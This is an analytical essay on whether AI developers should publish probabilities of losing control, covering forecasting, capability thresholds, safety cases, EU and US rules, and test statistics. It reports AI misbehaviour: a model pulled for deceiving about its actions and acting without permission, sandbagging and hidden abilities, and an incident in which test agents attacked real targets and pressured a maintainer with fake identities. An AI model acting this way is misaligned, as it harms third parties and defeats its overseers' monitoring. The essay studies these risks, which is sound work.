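Harford raised a different worry in the Financial Times on 23 September 2026, two weeks after Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10%. He asked whether exchanging such figures is a good way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them. People make forecasts to pass the time, attract attention or build a reputation, as well as to make better decisions. Even an accurate forecast may not help. He recalled a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave too little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

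This is another argument against a percentage alone, since a developer that had to describe each way it could lose control would be doing the thinking that the mainframe planners skipped.

Harford is more positive about the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which Tetlock helps to run. Its questions range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of humanity. People can check forecasts of the smaller losses against what happens, and the results may be evidence about the larger ones. A similar scale for loss of control might begin with an agent that exceeds its permissions and go on to one that evades its developer for a day and then for a month. Estimating the probability of the large event from the small ones would still be extrapolation, like extending the curve for terrorist attacks.

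Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *Prophecy* (2026), is more hostile to forecasting. Warburton, in *When tech bros predict the future boo loudly*, quotes her view that "predictions are often power plays". A forecast about AI can change what people do, whereas a forecast of rain doesn't cause rain. She told The Irish Times that an atmosphere of fear can make people hand power to those who don't deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety. She also thinks predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless".

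The newspaper illustrates this with two forecasts. A group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200, while the superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of this century. The forecasts are for different outcomes and have deadlines a century apart, so only some of the gap is disagreement. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which she could not say if people were entirely clueless.

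Her point about power also applies to reassuring numbers, since a company that announces a risk of 0.01% is trying to influence what people do. She also told The Irish Times that the people who bear most of the risk do not make the decisions. Supporters of a mandatory number make the same point.

Defenders of forecasting reply to both critics that people make predictions anyway, and that using numbers reveals disagreements that words can hide. The essay itself contains an example. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the term for someone who put the risk about a thousand times lower, and they take her remark as evidence that people misunderstand such figures. But if Khan had said only that she thought the risk was low, nobody would have noticed how much her meaning differed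 from theirs.

Numbers also let people work out what an opinion commits its holder to. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% but says she would raise it to 5% if an AI agent evaded its developer for a month. Her overall probability can't be smaller than the part of it that involves such an escape, so

P(escape) × 5% ≤ 0.1%

She must therefore think that the chance of an escape is at most 2%. If one happens next year, she has good reason to doubt the rest of her view, and other people can hold her to her estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same idea in its follow-up study, in which participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates the most. The benefit comes from comparing answers over time, so a developer that published one percentage on release day would provide little of it.

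Risk can also be quantified without a single probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends methods that separately measure how far the evidence supports an outcome (Belief) and how far it leaves the outcome possible (Plausibility).

### Uncertainty about safety

If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is low. Aryeh Englander made this point in a comment on AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that policies restricting AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Englander asked how they could be confident of this when they considered the risk impossible to estimate. They had also recommended policies that work for a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander agreed, but asked whether policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

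The essay partly anticipates this. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set these aside because the people calling for restrictions have to justify them. This is a consistent reason to reject a restriction that lacks support, but it isn't evidence that the restriction would make things worse. They left that separate claim for a later essay.

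The disagreement with Tegmark is therefore mostly about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on whoever wants to restrict AI, while Tegmark places it on whoever wants to release a superintelligence. The principle Narayanan and Kapoor start from could also support Tegmark, because people who never agreed to a release could reasonably reject the belief that the system is safe.

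Narayanan and Kapoor also urge caution about restrictions because even a guessed probability could seem to justify almost any measure, including a halt to AI development. A 1% chance of a billion deaths, for example, is an expected loss of 10 million lives. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Another reader of AI Snake Oil answered that "extremely unlikely" can mean anything from 2% to 0.0001%. Sensible people prepare for a 2% risk, as they do for a house fire, but may ignore a 0.0001% risk. An estimate within a factor of 100 or so would help to tell these apart, but the tournament gives little reason to think forecasters can be that accurate.

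### Whether the argument applies to one developer's system

In a preface added to their essay in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor say they generally favour quantitative forecasts, and that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on a long-running panel of AI experts. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. The original essay also accepts that a unique event can have a probability in principle, and it doesn't object to companies using forecasts for their own decisions. Its argument therefore applies to a regulator that blocks a release because of a developer's risk calculation, but not to a developer that calculates the risk for internal use.

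Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting milestones such as test results and economic effects, if they are well defined. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people gave a combined probability of 96% that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by performance in exams. Developers would face the same difficulty. People could forecast and check whether a copy of a model runs for a week on unauthorised computers, but the probability of that event might be a poor guide to the probability of permanent loss of control.

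The objection about past cases is weaker for a single system if it resembles earlier ones. Suppose a developer has 50 models of similar ability, none of which escaped human control. This rules out a very high risk, but the risk could still be high enough to worry about. If each model had a 5.8% chance of escaping, all 50 would still stay under control about one time in 20. To lower that limit to 0.1% by the same standard, the developer would need about 3,000 models with no escapes. And a superintelligence would by definition differ from earlier models in ability, the most important point of comparison.

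Track records also become more useful, because a developer's predictions about its own monitors, unlike forecasts about elections, concern the same kind of system as the final estimate. But those predictions would still cover only parts of that estimate.

A developer's estimate also avoids a problem that another commenter on AI Snake Oil, Malcolm Sharpe, found in P(doom). Policymakers need to know how much a measure would reduce the risk, but P(doom) already takes into account how the forecaster expects people to respond to the risk. A forecaster might give a low figure because she expects strict regulation, and a politician might then cite that figure as a reason not to regulate. Sharpe saw no clear baseline without safety measures, because companies work on control as part of making a useful product. For a single system, the developer can state which safeguards the estimate assumes and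 repeat the calculation without one of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor look only at reasons why estimates might be too high, because advocates were using high estimates to call for restrictions. If a company needed a low estimate to release a product, it would have a strong incentive to report one. By the same logic, regulators would then have to look just as hard for reasons why the estimate might be too low.

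One of their arguments applies to developers in full. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that a risk assessment has to allow for its own errors, and that for rare disasters this allowance often outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, so that part will always be a guess. Take the chain of events that gave a risk of 0.0004 for one model in one year. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the chain is badly mistaken, and that the risk would then be 10%, the total is

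0.95 × 0.0004 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0054

This is more than 13 times the original figure, and over nine-tenths of it comes from the two numbers that the developer guessed.

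## What laws and developers ask for in place of a probability

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires a developer to state, as a percentage, how likely people are to lose control of its system. Lawmakers and companies mostly ask what a model can do. If a model scores above a set level, called a capability threshold, on a test of a dangerous ability, the developer has to add safeguards. Whoever must judge the remaining danger usually grades it, for example as "low", or writes a safety case arguing that it is acceptable.

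### The case for testing abilities

Developers can test now whether a model is able to break into a computer network, but they can't yet measure how often a superintelligence would escape. People can also agree on a capability threshold while disagreeing about the probability of catastrophe. An engineer who puts that probability at 0.1% and a colleague who puts it at 40% may both accept that a model with a certain level of hacking skill should not have unsupervised internet access.

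There is a sound piece of reasoning behind this. If a route to losing control requires some ability, then

P(loss by this route) = P(the model has the ability) × P(loss, if it has the ability)

When tests show convincingly that the model lacks the ability, the first factor is close to zero and the second hardly matters. A developer can then skip the hardest questions, such as what the model would tend to do. This argument no longer holds once tests show that the model has the ability. The risk then depends on the model's tendencies and on the safeguards, and somebody has to judge how likely those safeguards are to fail.

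Companies can also act on test results, such as a comparison between two models, without settling on a probability. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

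Most proposals for stopping development also use thresholds instead of probabilities. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the conditions proposed for a pause have mostly been technical, such as a dangerous ability or evidence of misalignment. They would add a threshold based on whether people understand the research. Auditors would question the staff responsible for a piece of research, much of it now written by AI, and work on it would stop if nobody could explain it.

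### What OpenAI's thresholds leave out

OpenAI's main safety policy, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two capability thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability, meaning it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, meaning it could open new routes to severe harm, OpenAI must also have those safeguards in place during development. In August 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks and that the company was revising the framework.

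The 2025 version applies these levels to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. Abilities more closely related to losing control, such as undermining safeguards, copying itself and surviving without help, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), are in a separate list of research topics without such thresholds. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including that it can be measured. A company has good reason to want measurable thresholds, but this rule can keep a danger off the main list because nobody knows how to test for it.

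OpenAI has since proposed a more general limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards to cap how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a threshold. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this.

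The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Perplexity is precise, but it doesn't measure the probability of losing control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom, outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from internal code.

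At the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. This is closer to the question of control, but someone must still decide how much unmonitored behaviour is too much, which is the kind of judgement a threshold was supposed to avoid.

### Europe's requirement to estimate

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online, comes closer to Tegmark's demand than any American law. Every signatory has to assess the risk of loss of control, along with the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological,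 radiological and nuclear weapons.

Under Measure 3.3, a signatory must model each risk with methods that are at least "state of the art", starting from written scenarios and taking into account test results, past incidents and other evidence. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the Code's definition of risk modelling, which is a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. A developer therefore has to describe how its model could get out of control, which is a large part of what supporters of a mandatory probability estimate want.

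Measure 3.4 concerns likelihood. Signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm", again with state-of-the-art methods. But the estimate "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The drafters give three examples of an acceptable format:

- a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical";
- a matrix in words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high";
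- a matrix in numbers, with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros.

A qualitative estimate therefore satisfies the measure. AI Frontiers describes the Code as requiring an estimate that "quantifies" probability and severity, but the text does not require numbers. Specialists have not agreed that numerical methods are the state of the art. If they did, someone could argue that a word alone was no longer enough, but they would have to get around the Code's explicit permission to use words.

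The decision to release a model depends on Measure 4.1, under which signatories to the Code sort risks into tiers. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, and they may add its tendencies or estimates of risk. They can choose other criteria instead for some risks, but not for the four that every signatory must assess. Loss of control is one of those four, so signatories must have capability tiers for it, but they can leave probability out of them.

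METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has written a template for companies that want to comply. It lists the probability of harm among the factors a developer considers when deciding whether a risk is unacceptable. But it defines the unacceptable tier for cyberattacks by a model's ability to carry out sophisticated attacks by itself.

Signatories must also apply a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and the possibility that someone circumvents the safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, a company may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The margin partly replaces the range of probabilities that a numerical estimate would include. But the Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be, and a company that never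 quantifies its uncertainty will have trouble showing that its margin is big enough.

Signatories may use a probability distribution in one other place, the required estimate of when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They may also give a range of dates instead. A company could tell the EU's AI Office that it sees a 30% chance of reaching the next tier within a year, while describing the danger of that tier as "moderate".

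The Code's chairs assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years. The amount of computing is easy to verify but is weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous, so even deciding which systems need an assessment depends on a rough substitute for risk.

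### State laws in America

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, published shortly before the act passed, its main duties are that large developers must publish safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report security incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, and they can face fines.

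The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One of the listed causes is a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition's only guide to likelihood is the phrase "foreseeable and material". A developer has to describe how it assesses such risks and summarise the results, but neither requires a percentage. Jackson and colleagues note that the law, like the European Code, leaves the method of assessment largely undefined.

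SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The choice between words and numbers therefore has legal consequences. If a company put the risk at 0.01%, a prosecutor could examine how it arrived at that figure and perhaps show that its own staff had calculated 5%. Proving that the word "low" was false would be much harder, because the company could say it considers 5% low.

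In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it complies with the Californian law and the European Code. The company wrote that its process covers models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, for risks from its systems circumventing oversight. Covering internal models matters for loss of control because a system could escape before any customer has access to it. OpenAI also wrote that it still bases its management of the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026), so the governance framework mostly puts existing thresholds into legal terms.

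New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the state legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Someone would have had to decide how much risk is unreasonable, which is hard without some idea of the probability. The amended law follows California in requiring published safety frameworks and incident reports, so it doesn't require a percentage either.

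Illinois' SB 315 concerns audits. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and followed its own rules, but can't recompute a "low" rating the way it could recompute a calculated probability. How much the auditor can learn about likelihood will depend on how much of its reasoning the developer wrote down.

### Bills in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the proposal that comes closest to asking for a likelihood. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. The programme would collect data on the likelihood of incidents, including loss of control. Unlike Tegmark, the senators would make the government mainly responsible for this evidence, with developers supplying information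 and access. The bill would not require the probability of such incidents to stay below a set limit.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026, citing Politico, that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

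Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that Anthropic's underlying framework covers only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce about an imminent risk. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

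Most of the criticism has been about the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Zeteo read them as permission for a model to kill or injure up to 50 people at a time. That reading is unfair, because a limit on the government's power to block a model does not permit harm below that limit. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) made the better objection that the government could not use this power against a model likely to kill a few people, or one useful mainly for fraud.

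For loss of control, the words "foreseeable" and "imminent" matter more than the figures, because the figures cover only how bad the harm must be. The draft has no other wording on how likely or how soon it must be. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of killing 40 people and another has a 1% chance of killing a million. The first falls below the harm threshold, although it will probably kill people. The second has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, but a judge would have to decide whether a 1% chance counts as a foreseeable, imminent risk.

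Timing could be an even bigger problem. A model that copied itself to computers its developer couldn't reach might do no visible damage for months. People would already have lost control of it, perhaps permanently, but a lawyer for the company could still argue that no deaths were imminent. The draft lists evasion of control as a cause of harm, so the government would have to show that the evasion was about to lead to a disaster, and by then it could be too late to regain control.

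An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, and that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks. The Anthropic draft would override some state laws, including parts of California's.

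The two largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, now say they want binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI that the company would work with Congress on mandatory, "capability-based" national regulation. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a further set of principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent tests that could lead the government to block a model, and safety thresholds companies must meet before going further. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. Such a ban would still need a test of which systems are too powerful.

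Amodei wrote that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that the right choices can make them "very small" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He may be right, but a law would need a way to tell whether a company had made the risks that small.

None of these federal proposals had become law by the end of November 2026. Stanton says legislation has largely stalled but expects that to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

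### What "low" tells a reader

Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in words, such as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for its successor, Opus 5.5. In the company's first public report of this kind, a 2025 pilot on the older Claude Opus 4, staff described ways the model might sabotage the company's work or escape. They argued that the model showed no sign of consistent dangerous goals, that it would struggle to pursue such goals in secret, and that monitoring and security would probably catch an attempt. They concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

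This analysis is serious, and critics can challenge each part of it. But its conclusion is a judgement that combines the parts without a formula. Two reviewers could accept all the evidence and sign a report that calls the risk "very low", even if one thought the risk was one in a million and the other thought it was one in 200.

The change from "very low" to "low" is a warning to the public that the newer model may be more dangerous, and a company that wanted only to reassure people could have kept the old wording. But the public can't tell from the words alone whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, or whether the model is more dangerous or its tests were harder to interpret.

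Regulators also cannot combine verbal ratings into a cumulative risk. With four independent releases a year, if "low" means a 1% chance of losing control per release, the chance of at least one loss of control over a decade is about 33%. If it means 0.1%, the chance is about 4%. A regulator that received only the ratings could not tell from forty "low" ratings which of these risks it faced.

Anyone who approves a release because its risk is rated "low" has guessed how low the risk is without stating the guess. Defenders of ratings can argue that a made-up 0.1% would be no better, but it would at least make the guess explicit.

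Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on descriptions of ability rather than percentages. The September 2025 version sets "critical capability levels" for misuse and for AI systems that speed up AI research. It also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment, based on whether a model can reason about its own situation and act stealthily enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out that it would undermine human control. "Can't rule out" is still a standard of likelihood, and a strict one if applied literally, because very little can be ruled out completely. In practice, staff have to decide which possibilities are too remote to count.

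AI Frontiers noted that Meta's safety framework omitted loss of control at the time of its review.

### How a safety case works

When a model passes a threshold, a company needs a reason to continue. Google DeepMind plans to review a safety case, a structured argument for safety, before it releases a model that has reached one of its critical levels. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that engineers already write safety cases in industries where accidents can kill people.

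The writer begins with the main claim, for instance that using a model inside the company for six months poses no unacceptable risk of losing control. She then divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and continues until each one rests on evidence. One claim might be that the model can't disable its monitor, supported by a month of failed attempts by a team of specialists. Another might be that staff would shut the model down within ten minutes of an alarm, supported by drills. Reviewers look for "defeaters", reasons a claim could be false despite the evidence. For example, the model might have held back during the specialists' tests.

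Unlike a list of test scores, this format shows how the evidence is meant to support the conclusion. The company must also explain what happens if one safeguard fails. For advanced AI, the format remains mostly a plan. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposed structure for arguing that control measures would contain a powerful model even if it were misaligned, but write that nobody has yet demonstrated such a case.

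OpenAI has begun to build safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

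The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the practical steps. Developers would clean the training data so that it doesn't reward cheating, and have strong models attack the sandboxes, the isolated environments where training takes place. They would keep unalterable records of the models' actions, track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which training must stop. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the case, each with a veto, and the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an important alarm in time.

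These steps would make training safer, and some would produce data that a numerical estimate could use, such as how often the monitors miss a bad action. Neither account requires an estimate of the probability of losing control. The guidelines also cover only training, so they wouldn't answer Tegmark's question about a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which followed in November, extended review to later stages. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether its protections together are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access. "Sufficient" has the same difficulty as "low", although somebody has to defend the decision based on it.

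One obvious remedy is to state how confident the company is in the main claim. Suppose a safety case depends on five smaller claims, all of which have to be true, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the confidence in all five together is

0.95⁵ = 0.77

If the claims aren't independent, the probability that they are all true could be anywhere between 75% and 95%. If they are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one is false. The model might still behave well in that case, so to calculate the probability of losing control, someone also has to estimate how dangerous the system would be if a claim were false.

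Safety engineers have tried more elaborate calculations of confidence in safety arguments. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, researchers at NASA, reviewed the proposed techniques and showed that they could give implausible answers. The inventors had usually supported their techniques with an example that gave a sensible result, and had rarely tested them in experiments or against past projects. Graydon and Holloway advised against relying on such calculations to approve critical systems until the techniques had been validated further.

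In 2025 Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a safety case about the use of AI in cyberattacks. They also found it hard to justify the numbers. They used language models in place of experts, as SaferAI did, to make the judgements easier to repeat, though repeatable judgements can still be wrong. They found that trying to produce the numbers could improve the safety case.

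## Which inputs can be measured, and how well

The first disagreement about requiring developers to calculate a probability is over evidence. A calculation that chains conditions together, as reactor engineers do, needs figures for a system's ability, its harmful tendencies and the failure of its safeguards. Tests measure ability fairly well, at least when a model shows what it can do, but they measure tendencies much less well. Testers can measure ordinary failure rates for safeguards, but not the very low rates needed for a reassuring overall probability.

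### What a clean record proves

The standard that gave a limit of 5.8% for 50 models without an escape works for any number of clean runs. If a model completes n independent runs without once doing what its developer fears, the developer can rule out any failure rate p for which (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of such a record, is below 5%. This leaves

p ≤ 3/n (approximately)

A developer can rule out failure rates above 1% with 300 test runs if none of them fail. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million runs if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one does.

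At a failure rate of one in a million tasks, a company whose agents carried out a million tasks a day would still expect one failure a day, so this standard is not too strict for software that runs all the time.

Aerospace engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long NASA would have to test a program that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would have to run for more than a million years before testers could expect to see a failure, and 10,000 copies would need 114 years. Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. In one experimental program, removing faults cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that reaching the target would mean removing 23 faults, and that finding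 the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how confident a tester can be after a clean record. If she starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees no failure during a period t₀, the probability that the software survives a further period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and about a 1-in-1,000 chance of running another million. Anyone who expects a million hours after seeing only 1,000 must have more or less believed in the million before the test began. Past experience with similar products could justify that belief, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. This is the reference class problem again,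 even though software reliability has far more data than AI safety.

Their paper also complicates the comparison with aircraft by quoting the certification guidelines for airliner software. The drafters of those guidelines found no method they could trust enough to estimate the probability of remaining software errors, so they left out numerical requirements for such errors. Airliners as a whole have to meet numerical limits, but the case that their software is safe rests largely on good practice. British guidance for nuclear plants instead barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed designers towards separate backup systems. An AI regulator could similarly refuse to credit any safeguard with a failure rate below some minimum.

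Computers have since become fast enough to run many more simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that this helps, but thought it shifted the doubt to whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the results are judged correctly. They also said they had not set a universal limit, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence.

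AI developers can also run many tests quickly but have difficulty judging the results. If each test takes an hour, 1,000 copies of a model could complete three million tests in about four months. Someone then has to judge three million transcripts, and in practice another AI model would do much of that work. If the judge misses half the bad runs, detecting no failures in n tests rules out only failure rates above 6/n.

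The record also applies only to the version of the system that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the software for a long time again. Retraining a model to remove an unwanted behaviour may change how it behaves in many other situations too, so a developer can't simply count the old version's failure-free runs as evidence about the new one.

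### Ability

A model that breaks into a test network is clearly capable of doing so, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model may have lacked the skill, run out of time or not tried to succeed.

How much a model can do depends heavily on how long it is allowed to work. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) had a coding agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt 300 real software problems with different limits on the number of steps. The agent solved 12% of the problems in its shortest attempts, of up to four steps, and 29% in its longest, of nine to twelve. The comparison is imperfect because Overman and Bayati had also told the agent to plant faults in about half of the long attempts. They add that developers who report higher scores typically allow from 25 to over 100 steps. A capability score therefore means little without the step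 limit used, and for loss of control the relevant limit is the number of steps the system could take in actual use.

Concealment is harder to correct for. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can escape its controls, and gives it a series of tests that an able model would pass 80% of the time if it tried. If the model fails them all, the probability that it is able drops to

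(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%

If there is also a 30% chance that a model with the ability would hide it, the result is 4.7%. Better tests would lower this only to 3.2%, because tests that rely on the model's cooperation can't find an ability it is hiding. For this reason, the SaferAI researchers expect the chance of hidden ability to outweigh their other inputs, but the 30% used here is a guess.

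To measure a model's full ability, testers switch off filters, open up internet access and set difficult goals. These conditions suit that purpose, but they make it hard to learn how the model would behave in ordinary use.

### Ten runs in 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking skill. It ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

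Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 4% to 15%, so even for this fairly frequent behaviour the upper bound is nearly four times the lower. The rate also differs between models. AISI attributes two of the actions, both from a single run, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which therefore accounts for the other nine runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% range |
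|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | Under 1% to 15% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Up to about 7% |

The overall 8% doesn't describe any one of these models. If the institute had used Mythos 5 for every run, the figure would probably have been more than twice as high.

It also isn't the rate at which customers would see such behaviour. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, which block dangerous requests and actions. It says these configurations are not commercially available. It also did not tell the agents to avoid real targets. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to solve the challenge, although it wasn't. That mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents did the same in some runs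 where they had everything they needed.

The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters. AISI, which had judged that risk acceptable with earlier models, writes that it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity. Neither had published a probability before the exercise. If AISI had published one, whether 0.1% or 20%, outsiders would now know something about how well its staff can predict such tendencies.

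Even a much lower rate could matter for a company that runs many tasks. If the rate in ordinary use were 1,000 times lower, a company running a million comparable tasks a day would still have about 80 of these runs daily. But the factor of 1,000 is invented, and the institute says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

The 8% is even further from a probability of losing control. The agents were trying to complete the exercise they had been given. None tried to break out of the isolated machines or attack AISI's own systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Of the conditions in the chain, the 8% comes closest to measuring the tendency to act against the developer's wishes, but nobody knows how strongly going too far in pursuit of a task is linked to resisting shutdown.

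The incident also offers some evidence about detection. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July. Staff found most of the actions only when they went back through the transcripts. AISI has since begun building monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a test. It is also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, so the number of bad runs in its history is uncertain too.

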